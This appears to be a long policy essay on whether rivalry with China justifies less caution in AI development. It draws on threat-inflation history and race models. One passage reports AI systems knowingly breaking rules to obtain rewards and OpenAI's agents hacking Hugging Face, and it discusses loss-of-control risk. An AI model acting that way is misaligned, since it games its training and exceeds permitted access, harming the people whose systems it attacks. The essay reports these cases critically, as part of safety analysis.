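| Labelling | September 2025 | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content |
| Human-like services | July 2026 | AI that imitates a person, such as a companion chatbot |

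These rules burden companies. As the July deadline approached, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that safety rules slow only the United States.

Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), published the day after Trump's interview aired, quotes a reply from Xiao Qian, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University. She said China had built a fairly complete regulatory system, with dedicated rules for human-like AI and for agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). The Communist Party runs the newspaper, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution.

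"Fairly complete" overstates China's AI regulation. China had no general AI law in 2025, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the State Council had been working on one since mid-2023. Many of the existing rules protect the Party as well as the public, because they require companies to censor sensitive political topics. A model that passes tests on topics such as Tiananmen Square can still help someone make a weapon.

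The rules also focus on services offered to the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a very capable system and use it internally, for instance to speed up its research, without the assessment that a public chatbot needs. People who fear losing control of advanced AI worry about this kind of internal use.

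China has addressed such dangers mainly through softer measures. A 2024 resolution by the Party leadership proposed an "AI security oversight system". In February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and proposed international cooperation to prevent substantial risks. Neither step by itself obliges a company to stop training a dangerous model.

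## What happens to information and dissent when AI becomes a patriotic cause?

A government that wants to know whether China is racing to AGI needs analysts who will report that it isn't, if that is what they find. Appeals to rivalry can make such analysts scarcer and their superiors less willing to listen. One of the best-studied examples is the period before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when the Bush administration convinced most Americans that Iraq was an urgent threat, although people inside and outside the government already had the information to refute nearly all of its claims.

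### How a threat gets exaggerated

In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) gives four signs, any one of which distinguishes threat inflation from ordinary caution: claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case assumptions on many unrelated questions at once, a stricter standard for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence, and circular reasoning. Officials reasoned in a circle about Iraq when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. Someone making the same mistake about AI would cite Beijing's desire to dominate the world as evidence that it has a secret AGI project, and the project as evidence of that desire.

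Alarming estimates bring rewards to the people who make or promote them. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the benefits of responding to a threat go to a few groups, which then promote the threat, while the costs are spread too thinly for anyone to organise against them. In the Iraqi case, the US government paid for intelligence from defectors linked to an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam's fall. Analysts also have an incentive to warn of danger, because they may be called prudent even if it never appears, whereas dismissing a real danger may help to lose a war.

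Secrecy then makes the estimates hard to check. Shortly before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, the White House published part of an intelligence estimate but, according to Kaufmann, withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one, State Department analysts concluded that the aluminium tubes at the centre of the nuclear case were not for nuclear use. The government declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion. Outsiders can look up whether a Chinese plan mentions AGI, but they can't check an official's claim about a hidden laboratory if it rests on a classified report.

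When people lack facts about a rival, they tend to assume that it shares their aims and reasoning, a habit called mirror-imaging. According to Transformer, American policymakers and technology leaders have turned China into a mirror for "their own fears and dreams of AGI". Someone who believes that the first country to reach AGI will rule the world finds it natural to assume that Beijing believes this too.

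People also tend to think worse of a rival's motives than of their own. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) argues that nearly all the biases psychologists had recently discovered make hawkish advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. For example, people explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and took them as the writers' real opinions even when they knew the writers hadn't chosen their side. When people already distrust a rival, they take its hostile acts as proof of bad character but assume that circumstances forced its friendly ones. An American who thinks this way would see a Chinese export ban as proof of hostility and a Chinese offer of safety talks as a sign that US chip controls were hurting China.

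Thinking harder may not help. In another experiment they cite, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. Deciding in groups may not help either. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on groups, and one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction.

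Kahneman and Renshon's evidence comes from experiments that did not involve international conflict, and they say that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in any particular decision. They offer the biases as hypotheses for historians to check against what leaders believed at the time.

Finally, people who disagree come under suspicion. Kaufmann writes that patriotism makes it very hard to argue in public that a foreign opponent may not have hostile intentions. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none of them questioned the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat. In two weeks of television news in early 2003, sceptical Americans made up only 4% of the people quoted.

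He also explains how a faction that is losing an argument can win by changing the question. In 2002 most experts agreed that the United States could contain Iraq within its region. Instead of refuting them, the administration asked whether anyone could deter Saddam from attacking Americans, which divided its opponents. In AI policy, a politician who can't persuade voters that safety rules are bad can ask them instead who should win the race with China. So far this seems to have worked less well than it did with Iraq, since in most polls a majority still supports the rules.

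Kaufmann's explanation is disputed. He and Ronald Krebs defended competing accounts in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), in *Security Studies*, argues that neither presidential power nor fear after the September 11 attacks explains the failure. If patriotism itself silenced the opposition, as the article's title suggests, the risk for AI policy is greater, because a debate could fail in the same way without a terrorist attack or a president determined to go to war.

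### Three earlier alarms

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when it began. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about its military uses. Physicists who had fled Europe knew how good their German colleagues were and assumed the Germans would see the same possibilities and get the same support. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and the research continued on a small scale.

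In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the advancing Allied armies, captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon, as he recounted in his 1947 book *Alsos*. American policy did not change, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

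Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 because the original reason for it no longer applied. He recalled in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985 that he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They therefore did not hear the argument for stopping from the one scientist who acted on it. Rotblat also recalled that security officers had a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union.

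The "missile gap" followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. In August 1958 an American intelligence estimate, since declassified, judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates of Soviet numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones.

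An estimate of 21 September 1961, based on satellite photographs, settled the question of a missile gap by putting the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Historians usually give the true number of operational missiles as about four. Kennedy had already asked Congress to speed up American missile programmes before this estimate. Talk of a gap faded, but the build-up continued, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

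In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year AI programme to build computers that could reason with knowledge. The following year the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that America could lose its lead in computing. American companies formed a joint research consortium, and Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to make such ventures easier. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a Strategic Computing programme that spent about $1 billion over a decade.

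The Japanese project was real, and its leaders published their plans and results. The Americans overestimated only how well it would work. It relied on specialised machines, while ordinary computers kept getting cheaper and faster. By the time it ended in 1992, Japan had spent roughly $400 million on it, and observers widely considered it a failure. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. The American antitrust law stayed in force, though DARPA had cut back its own AI research in the late 1980s, mainly because the American results were disappointing too.

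None of these alarms was foolish at first, and the American response to the last one funded some useful research. But each mistake took four to ten years to discover, and by then the programmes had staff, budgets and new justifications. A government that exaggerates China's progress today might learn the truth only after it has dropped the safety rules it was told it couldn't keep.

### Critics and the enemy

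On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the dangers of advanced AI. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, scientists from North American universities, took part, and the Chinese experts Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Critics attacked the panel before it began. The conservative site Daily Wire ran the headline *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, and Fox News wrote that Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Representative Pat Harrigan said Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI.

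The critics had a point about the guests, since both men have advised the Chinese government on AI. This is a reason to be cautious about Xue's praise of Chinese regulation, although he also admitted that it "still has weaknesses and problems". It matters much less to what Zeng said about the technology. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he says that nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Many Western scientists say the same, and whether the claim is true doesn't depend on whether Chinese officials agree with it.

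Some opponents did address the substance. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but objected to discussing them with a foreign adversary. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had called Sanders's proposed ban on new data centres "idiocy" that would give China an edge. Warner's criticism appeals to rivalry, but Sanders could answer it with evidence because it concerns the effects of a policy, whereas he could hardly disprove a charge of partnership with China by talking about AI.

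Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Sanders welcomed the news that the two presidents planned to discuss AI risks.

Trump's September remark that critics of AI might be playing into China's hands was vaguer and covered more people. According to Financial Express, those then calling for a slower pace included Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of America's leading AI developers. Trump did not name a critic or describe any contact with Beijing. A suggestion that vague is almost impossible to refute, and Trump could make it without answering the critics' arguments.

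### Is China behind the opposition to data centres?

People have made the accusation most often about the campaign against data centres, and it is partly true. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is the lead investor in Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah. When residents protested in May 2026, he said he had found "two cells inside of Utah", a nonprofit and a consultancy that he accused of working for the Chinese government (KERA News, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). He called his evidence irrefutable. He later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation lawsuit (Richards, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, 2026).

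Government officials also took up the theory. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that foreign "dark money" paid for some of it. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, and Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy and commerce committee, asked the FBI director and two of Trump's technology advisers for a briefing on the evidence. Asking for evidence is sensible, but it would have been better to do so before making the claim.

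There have been real foreign operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banning a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose operators wrote social media posts against American data centres. They gave their instructions in Chinese and posed as Americans online. OpenAI thought a private Chinese firm probably ran the accounts for provincial governments. In August, Walker's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported on roughly 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm. According to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, China ran a similar operation in 2022, when covert accounts posing as Texans encouraged opposition to rare-earth processing plants.

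But these operations reached few people. OpenAI rated the campaigns it found 1 and 2 on a six-point impact scale, which means there was no evidence that the intended audience meaningfully engaged with them. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign that the operators had succeeded. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI wants to build data centres. The company therefore had a reason to exaggerate the Chinese role, which makes its finding of little impact more credible.

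The consultancy Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centres by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026 (*New York Times*, cited in Roth, 2026, *Whose AI?*). That is about four a day across all three countries, and some were not aimed at Americans. In March, 71% of Americans and 63% of Republicans told Gallup that they would oppose a data centre in their area. A few hundred unpopular accounts can't explain such widespread opposition.

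Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviews the evidence and finds most of it weak. He accepts that activist groups funded by a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party have helped block data centres in one or two places. Officials can investigate that funding without treating everyone who complains about an electricity bill as a suspect.

### Pressure on critics in China

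Chinese experts can warn about AI in public, at least when the warning fits official policy. Zeng told Sanders's audience he supported a call to stop developing superintelligence, and Xue said the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries. Neither criticised the Party, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to welcome both messages.

Clear public cases of Chinese officials denouncing an AI safety researcher as an American agent are hard to find, though censorship would hide some and fear would prevent others by keeping people quiet. Some evidence suggests a subtler pressure, which comes partly from Washington. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance,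 made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it fits how suspicion works in the United States. A Chinese official who proposes caution while Americans announce a race can look naive or worse.

### Necessary secrecy and justified alarms

Governments need some secrets. If an agency publishes how it knows what a Chinese laboratory is doing, it may lose the source. President Eisenhower had this problem with the missile gap. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he couldn't show them to the public without revealing the flights. Secret satellites later showed that the gap did not exist. The secrecy protected the evidence but also kept it from voters during an election.

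A government can keep its sources secret and still show decision-makers where its analysts disagree. The missile estimates did this by recording the services' dissents. This may not be enough, because decision-makers may not read them. Members of Congress could read the full classified estimate on Iraq before they voted in 2002, but reportedly only a handful did.

Some warnings about a rival are right, so discounting all of them would also be a mistake. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of Europe in the 1930s, when more politicians should have attributed Hitler's behaviour to his character instead of excusing it as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles. American intelligence has also underestimated the Soviet Union, the opposite of its mistake over the missile gap. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but they had already tested one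 that August.

Dissenters are sometimes the ones raising the alarm, so none of this is a reason to suspect people who disagree. Winston Churchill was out of office for most of the 1930s, and many of his colleagues thought him a warmonger. He relied partly on figures leaked to him by worried officials. Some of those figures overstated the strength of the German air force, but he was right that Hitler was a threat.

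## Does "if we don't build it, they will" justify less caution?

Some alarms about a rival are right, so suppose this one is, and China means to build superintelligence as soon as it can. A government that believes this still has several steps to take before it has a reason to skip a safety test. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The rival will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
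2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. Caution would cost us a meaningful part of our lead.
4. The rival's victory would be worse than the extra risk of an accident that we run by being less careful.
5. No agreement to slow down together is possible.
6. Therefore we should be less careful.

The conclusion depends on all of the first four claims. The claim about agreements is hardly a separate one, because if a rival would keep an agreement to slow down, it is false that they will build the technology whatever we do.

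The case for dropping a safeguard depends on how much it changes the chances of defeat and of an accident, and on how bad each would be. Suppose a safeguard lowers a country's chance of winning by five percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by two. Dropping it then makes sense only if the rival's victory would be more than two-fifths as bad as the catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but any real decision has the same structure, and the answer will differ between safeguards, such as a two-week test and a two-year moratorium.

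### The case for racing

The fullest case is still Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading country would probably be able to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, for instance by sending swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage the weapons.

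He calls the hope for an AI safety treaty "fanciful" because a side that cheated by secretly starting a crash programme might gain a decisive advantage within months. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little.

Aschenbrenner still wants the United States to be careful. He thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation, and he wants a lead of about two years so that America can use part of it for safety, perhaps by stopping for six months at a critical moment to make sure it can control its systems. Once China can see that it will lose, he would have Washington offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules.

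This is a much better argument than "if we don't build it, they will", because it explains how speed could improve safety. It supports less caution now only if the country will use the time it gains to be more careful later, when caution is worth more. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They point out that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend, and that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Even a government with better intentions would have to stop just when it seemed to have the most to lose by stopping.

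In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Amodei's plan was more specific than most such proposals. The coalition would have "robust military superiority" and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Adversaries would eventually be better off accepting its terms than competing.

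Official statements have stressed America's lead in AI but mostly left out how the country would use it. In an executive order of January 2025, quoted by Abiri, Trump promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In September 2026 he said that America was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. His administration also promises to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Nobody favours unnecessary barriers, so the phrase leaves open which safeguards are worth keeping.

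### How Amodei's position changed

By 2026 Amodei was writing more about how fast the technology was moving than about who was ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

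On 12 September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

In 2024 Amodei treated cooperation with adversaries as something democracies would obtain after pulling ahead. In the later essay, cooperation is part of how to get through the dangerous period, and he no longer treats moving fast as responsible in itself. He may not think any better of the Chinese government. Someone can consistently want both chip controls and a slower pace, since a larger lead leaves more time for testing. But he has evidently stopped believing that an industry under competitive pressure can only hurry, so people who argue for racing can no longer simply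 cite him as an ally.

### Would a lead last?

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on how much AI speeds up military research. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, research runs ten times as fast, and a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had. At that rate, a six-month lead equals five years, which is useful but wouldn't normally let one great power disarm another. For six months to equal 20 years, research would have to run 40 times as fast. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves itself quickly enough. Since the present gap seems to be months, his case for urgency depends on that faster self-improvement.

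Mateusz also uses Iraq as an example, but to make the opposite point, listing it with Vietnam and Afghanistan as wars in which the United States was far more powerful and still failed to install the government it wanted. The two uses are compatible because the coalition had to drive an army out of Kuwait in 1991, whereas the Americans were trying to build a political order after 2003. Superintelligence might likewise let a country destroy its rival's forces without enabling it to impose its values. This is a good reason to distrust promises about what America could do with a victory, but it is less comforting to a country that fears losing, because that country could still be disarmed.

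Abiri offers the best evidence that leads in AI are short-lived. He argues that the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that winning without safeguards makes a country safer. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing partly to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs.

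Some of his figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The gap on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were approaching the highest scores the test allows, so a large gap was hardly possible. More importantly, Aschenbrenner predicts that the pattern will break once AI does most AI research, and earlier data can't refute that prediction.

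There are still reasons to doubt him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's models, but not over a country one step behind. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could prevent this by sabotage or theft. AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, and only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

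Aschenbrenner agrees about theft and concludes that American companies must lock down their laboratories. If they don't secure their models, speeding up the American programme also speeds up the Chinese one. Locking down laboratories is a form of caution, and it would slow research by making it harder for colleagues to share ideas. So even the leading advocate of racing accepts some delay where he thinks the danger is serious.

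### What does caution cost?

Abiri is less convincing when he argues that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation. His example is the "sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator runs for trying out new products, which cut the time firms needed to get authorisation by 40%. But that figure compares the sandbox with the regulator's own ordinary procedure, so it doesn't show that regulated firms move faster than unregulated ones.

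Abiri's figures on American drug approvals have the same problem. After Congress reformed the process, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, but even a review that short could use up most or all of the American lead in AI. He also cites a survey of investors as early evidence from AI regulation, although its questions were about "digital assets", a term that usually means cryptocurrencies.

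Evidence that some rules do not slow innovation does not show that no rules do. Abiri admits this, and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He thinks a rule's design matters far more than whether the rule exists. That is sensible, but much weaker than his claim that the promises of deregulation are all false.

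Abiri's most relevant case is from China. Regulators there held back ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. Abiri mentions this as evidence that Chinese developers have rules to obey too, but it also shows that a rule about releasing AI models can delay a release by half a year. Most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once companies had standardised their documents, so much of the delay may have been a one-off result of setting the system up.

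China narrowed the gap with the United States while these rules were in force, though it might have done so faster without them. Anyone who says that a testing requirement would make the United States lose the race still has to explain why China's requirement did not stop it from narrowing the gap.

### Accident or defeat

Rendall and colleagues identify three ways a race could go badly for the United States: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the technology. Appeals to rivalry usually mention only the danger of losing, but a race increases the other two dangers for the leading country as well as for the one behind.

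The more a country could gain by winning the race, the greater the danger of war. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, a country about to lose has a reason to attack while it still can, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start. *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that Mateusz summarises, argues that the assumptions that make racing attractive also imply its dangers. Rendall and his co-authors are not sure that such a war would happen, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But officials who dismiss superintelligence wouldn't race for it either, so anyone who expects their scepticism to prevent war can't also say that China is certain to race.

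The risk of losing control of AI is harder to estimate. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already break rules knowingly to obtain the rewards they are trained to seek, and cite investigations of an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident fell far short of ending humanity. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none. This uncertainty does little to support racing, since even a small chance of extinction weighs heavily against a small gain in speed.

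Advocates of racing reasonably reply that safety researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them. *Against racing to AGI* grants that this may be true of technical work but raises two objections. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping. And if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Faster development could also bring in more money for safety, though a company in a close race will be tempted to spend it on getting ahead.

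Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, objected in TIME in 2023 to calling AI development an arms race. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner here may be the AI itself, which would make rushing the losing move. She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would.

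Grace's comparison of AI development to crossing thin ice shows why being more responsible than a rival is a poor excuse for racing, since two careful runners strain the ice more than one. But the comparison assumes something that is in dispute, that everyone who crosses slowly can still have the riches on the other side. Aschenbrenner thinks whoever crosses first may keep the others out for good, and a person who believes that will accept a greater risk.

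### If the rival races anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the dispute as a simple game between two countries. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, first as advocates of racing see it and then after each of the philosophers' corrections. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| View | Both hold back | It races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
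| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After also doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the advocates' view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after their corrections.

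That is only just true. With the paper's final numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to race. But these numbers understate the paper's case. If coming first brings no decisive advantage, losing is also less terrible, and the payoff for losing should be higher than 0. Once it passes 1, the payoff when both countries race, holding back is better even against a rival who races. Holding back is also better if a race between both countries is so likely to end in extinction that it is worse than defeat, a possibility mentioned in a footnote and then set aside.

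They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think nobody is in that situation, because a country's own choice affects whether its rival races. Aschenbrenner would answer that Beijing will join in anyway once AI companies' revenues grow very quickly and software begins to replace engineers. Restraint by the US government would not hide those changes, but it could affect whether Beijing sees a large industry to compete with or a threat to its survival, which call for different responses.

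His objection to treaties is strongest against limits on how capable AI may be, because a country that cheated could gain a great deal. It is much weaker against sharing ways of keeping AI under control. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country can share these methods without trusting the other side. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

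### What evidence would settle it?

The claim that caution slows development is the argument's easiest premise to check. Developers know how many days each test adds before a release, and outside auditors could verify the figures. A government could then compare the delay from a particular rule with the best estimate of the country's lead, instead of arguing about whether regulation in general would make the country fall behind.

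Most of the dispute is about whether a lead would last and whether losing the race would be worse than the added risk of an accident. Evidence on the first question will come from how the gap between the leading developers changes as AI takes over more of their research. If the gap stays at a few months, Aschenbrenner's central prediction will look much weaker. If it widens quickly, he may be right, although governments would then have little time to respond.

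Evidence about accidents will also arrive late. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, no one can determine how hard very capable AI is to control until it exists. Until then, governments have to rely on tests of weaker models and on incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

Evidence can only partly settle how bad the rival's victory would be. Historians and China specialists can say something about how Beijing would use overwhelming power. But two people who accept their account may still disagree about whether a lasting foreign dictatorship would be nearly as bad as human extinction or a tenth as bad. With the invented numbers above, someone who held the first view would drop the safeguard, and someone who held the second would keep it.

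## How does fear of a rival change how much care developers take?

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, a country can only race or hold back. A real developer also decides how carefully to race, for example by choosing how many weeks to test an AI system before releasing it. In three mathematical models of that choice, a developer who minds losing more takes less care, or at best the same. The models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and on whether it helps to know how far ahead the rival is.

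### How a careful leader ends up taking risks

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple model of a race to build AI. Each team has a fixed capability for building AI and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

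A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer the disaster.)

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by going below *s* − *g*, which gives it a chance of success just under *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the loser. So it will undercut the leader whenever

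*s* − *g* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most *g*/*e*, or 1 if *g*/*e* is larger than that. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give, though they don't write out the inequality. With a gap of 0.2, it works out as follows.

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
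| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row and would prefer to be completely safe. It takes risks only because a more careful leader would lose to a less careful rival. This is the logic of "if we don't build it, they will". Within the model, the leader is right to follow it, but the result is that two teams that detest each other run an 80% risk. If they had disliked each other less, the same team would have won safely.

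Since only the ratio of the gap to enmity matters, a false belief about the gap can do as much harm as hostility. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss false beliefs, but their formula can be applied to them. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the real gap is 0.2, so the risk would be 60% if both sides knew the gap. If both believe the gap is only 0.1, the leader drops its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, the same as if enmity had doubled. The leader's mistake alone would raise the risk this much, because the leader still wins and only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

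Exaggerating the lead can also backfire. If both teams think the gap is 0.3, the leader feels secure enough to choose a safety level of 0.6, and the trailing team cuts its level to 0.3, expecting only to draw level. Because the real gap is smaller, the trailing team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In this example, an accurate estimate is safer than a small error in either direction.

### Does knowing more about the rival help?

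Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
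|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest throughout when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has an even chance of winning anyway, so cutting corners may only spoil its own victory. The paper's abstract says that the danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The third row is an exception. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

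The exception arises because what teams know affects which of them take risks. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams also know each other's capability, two strong teams will cut corners too if they are closely matched.

Nobody can now choose ignorance of who is ahead as a policy, because public benchmarks give every developer a rough idea. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that ignorance in practice, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which rivals need to reach any agreement.

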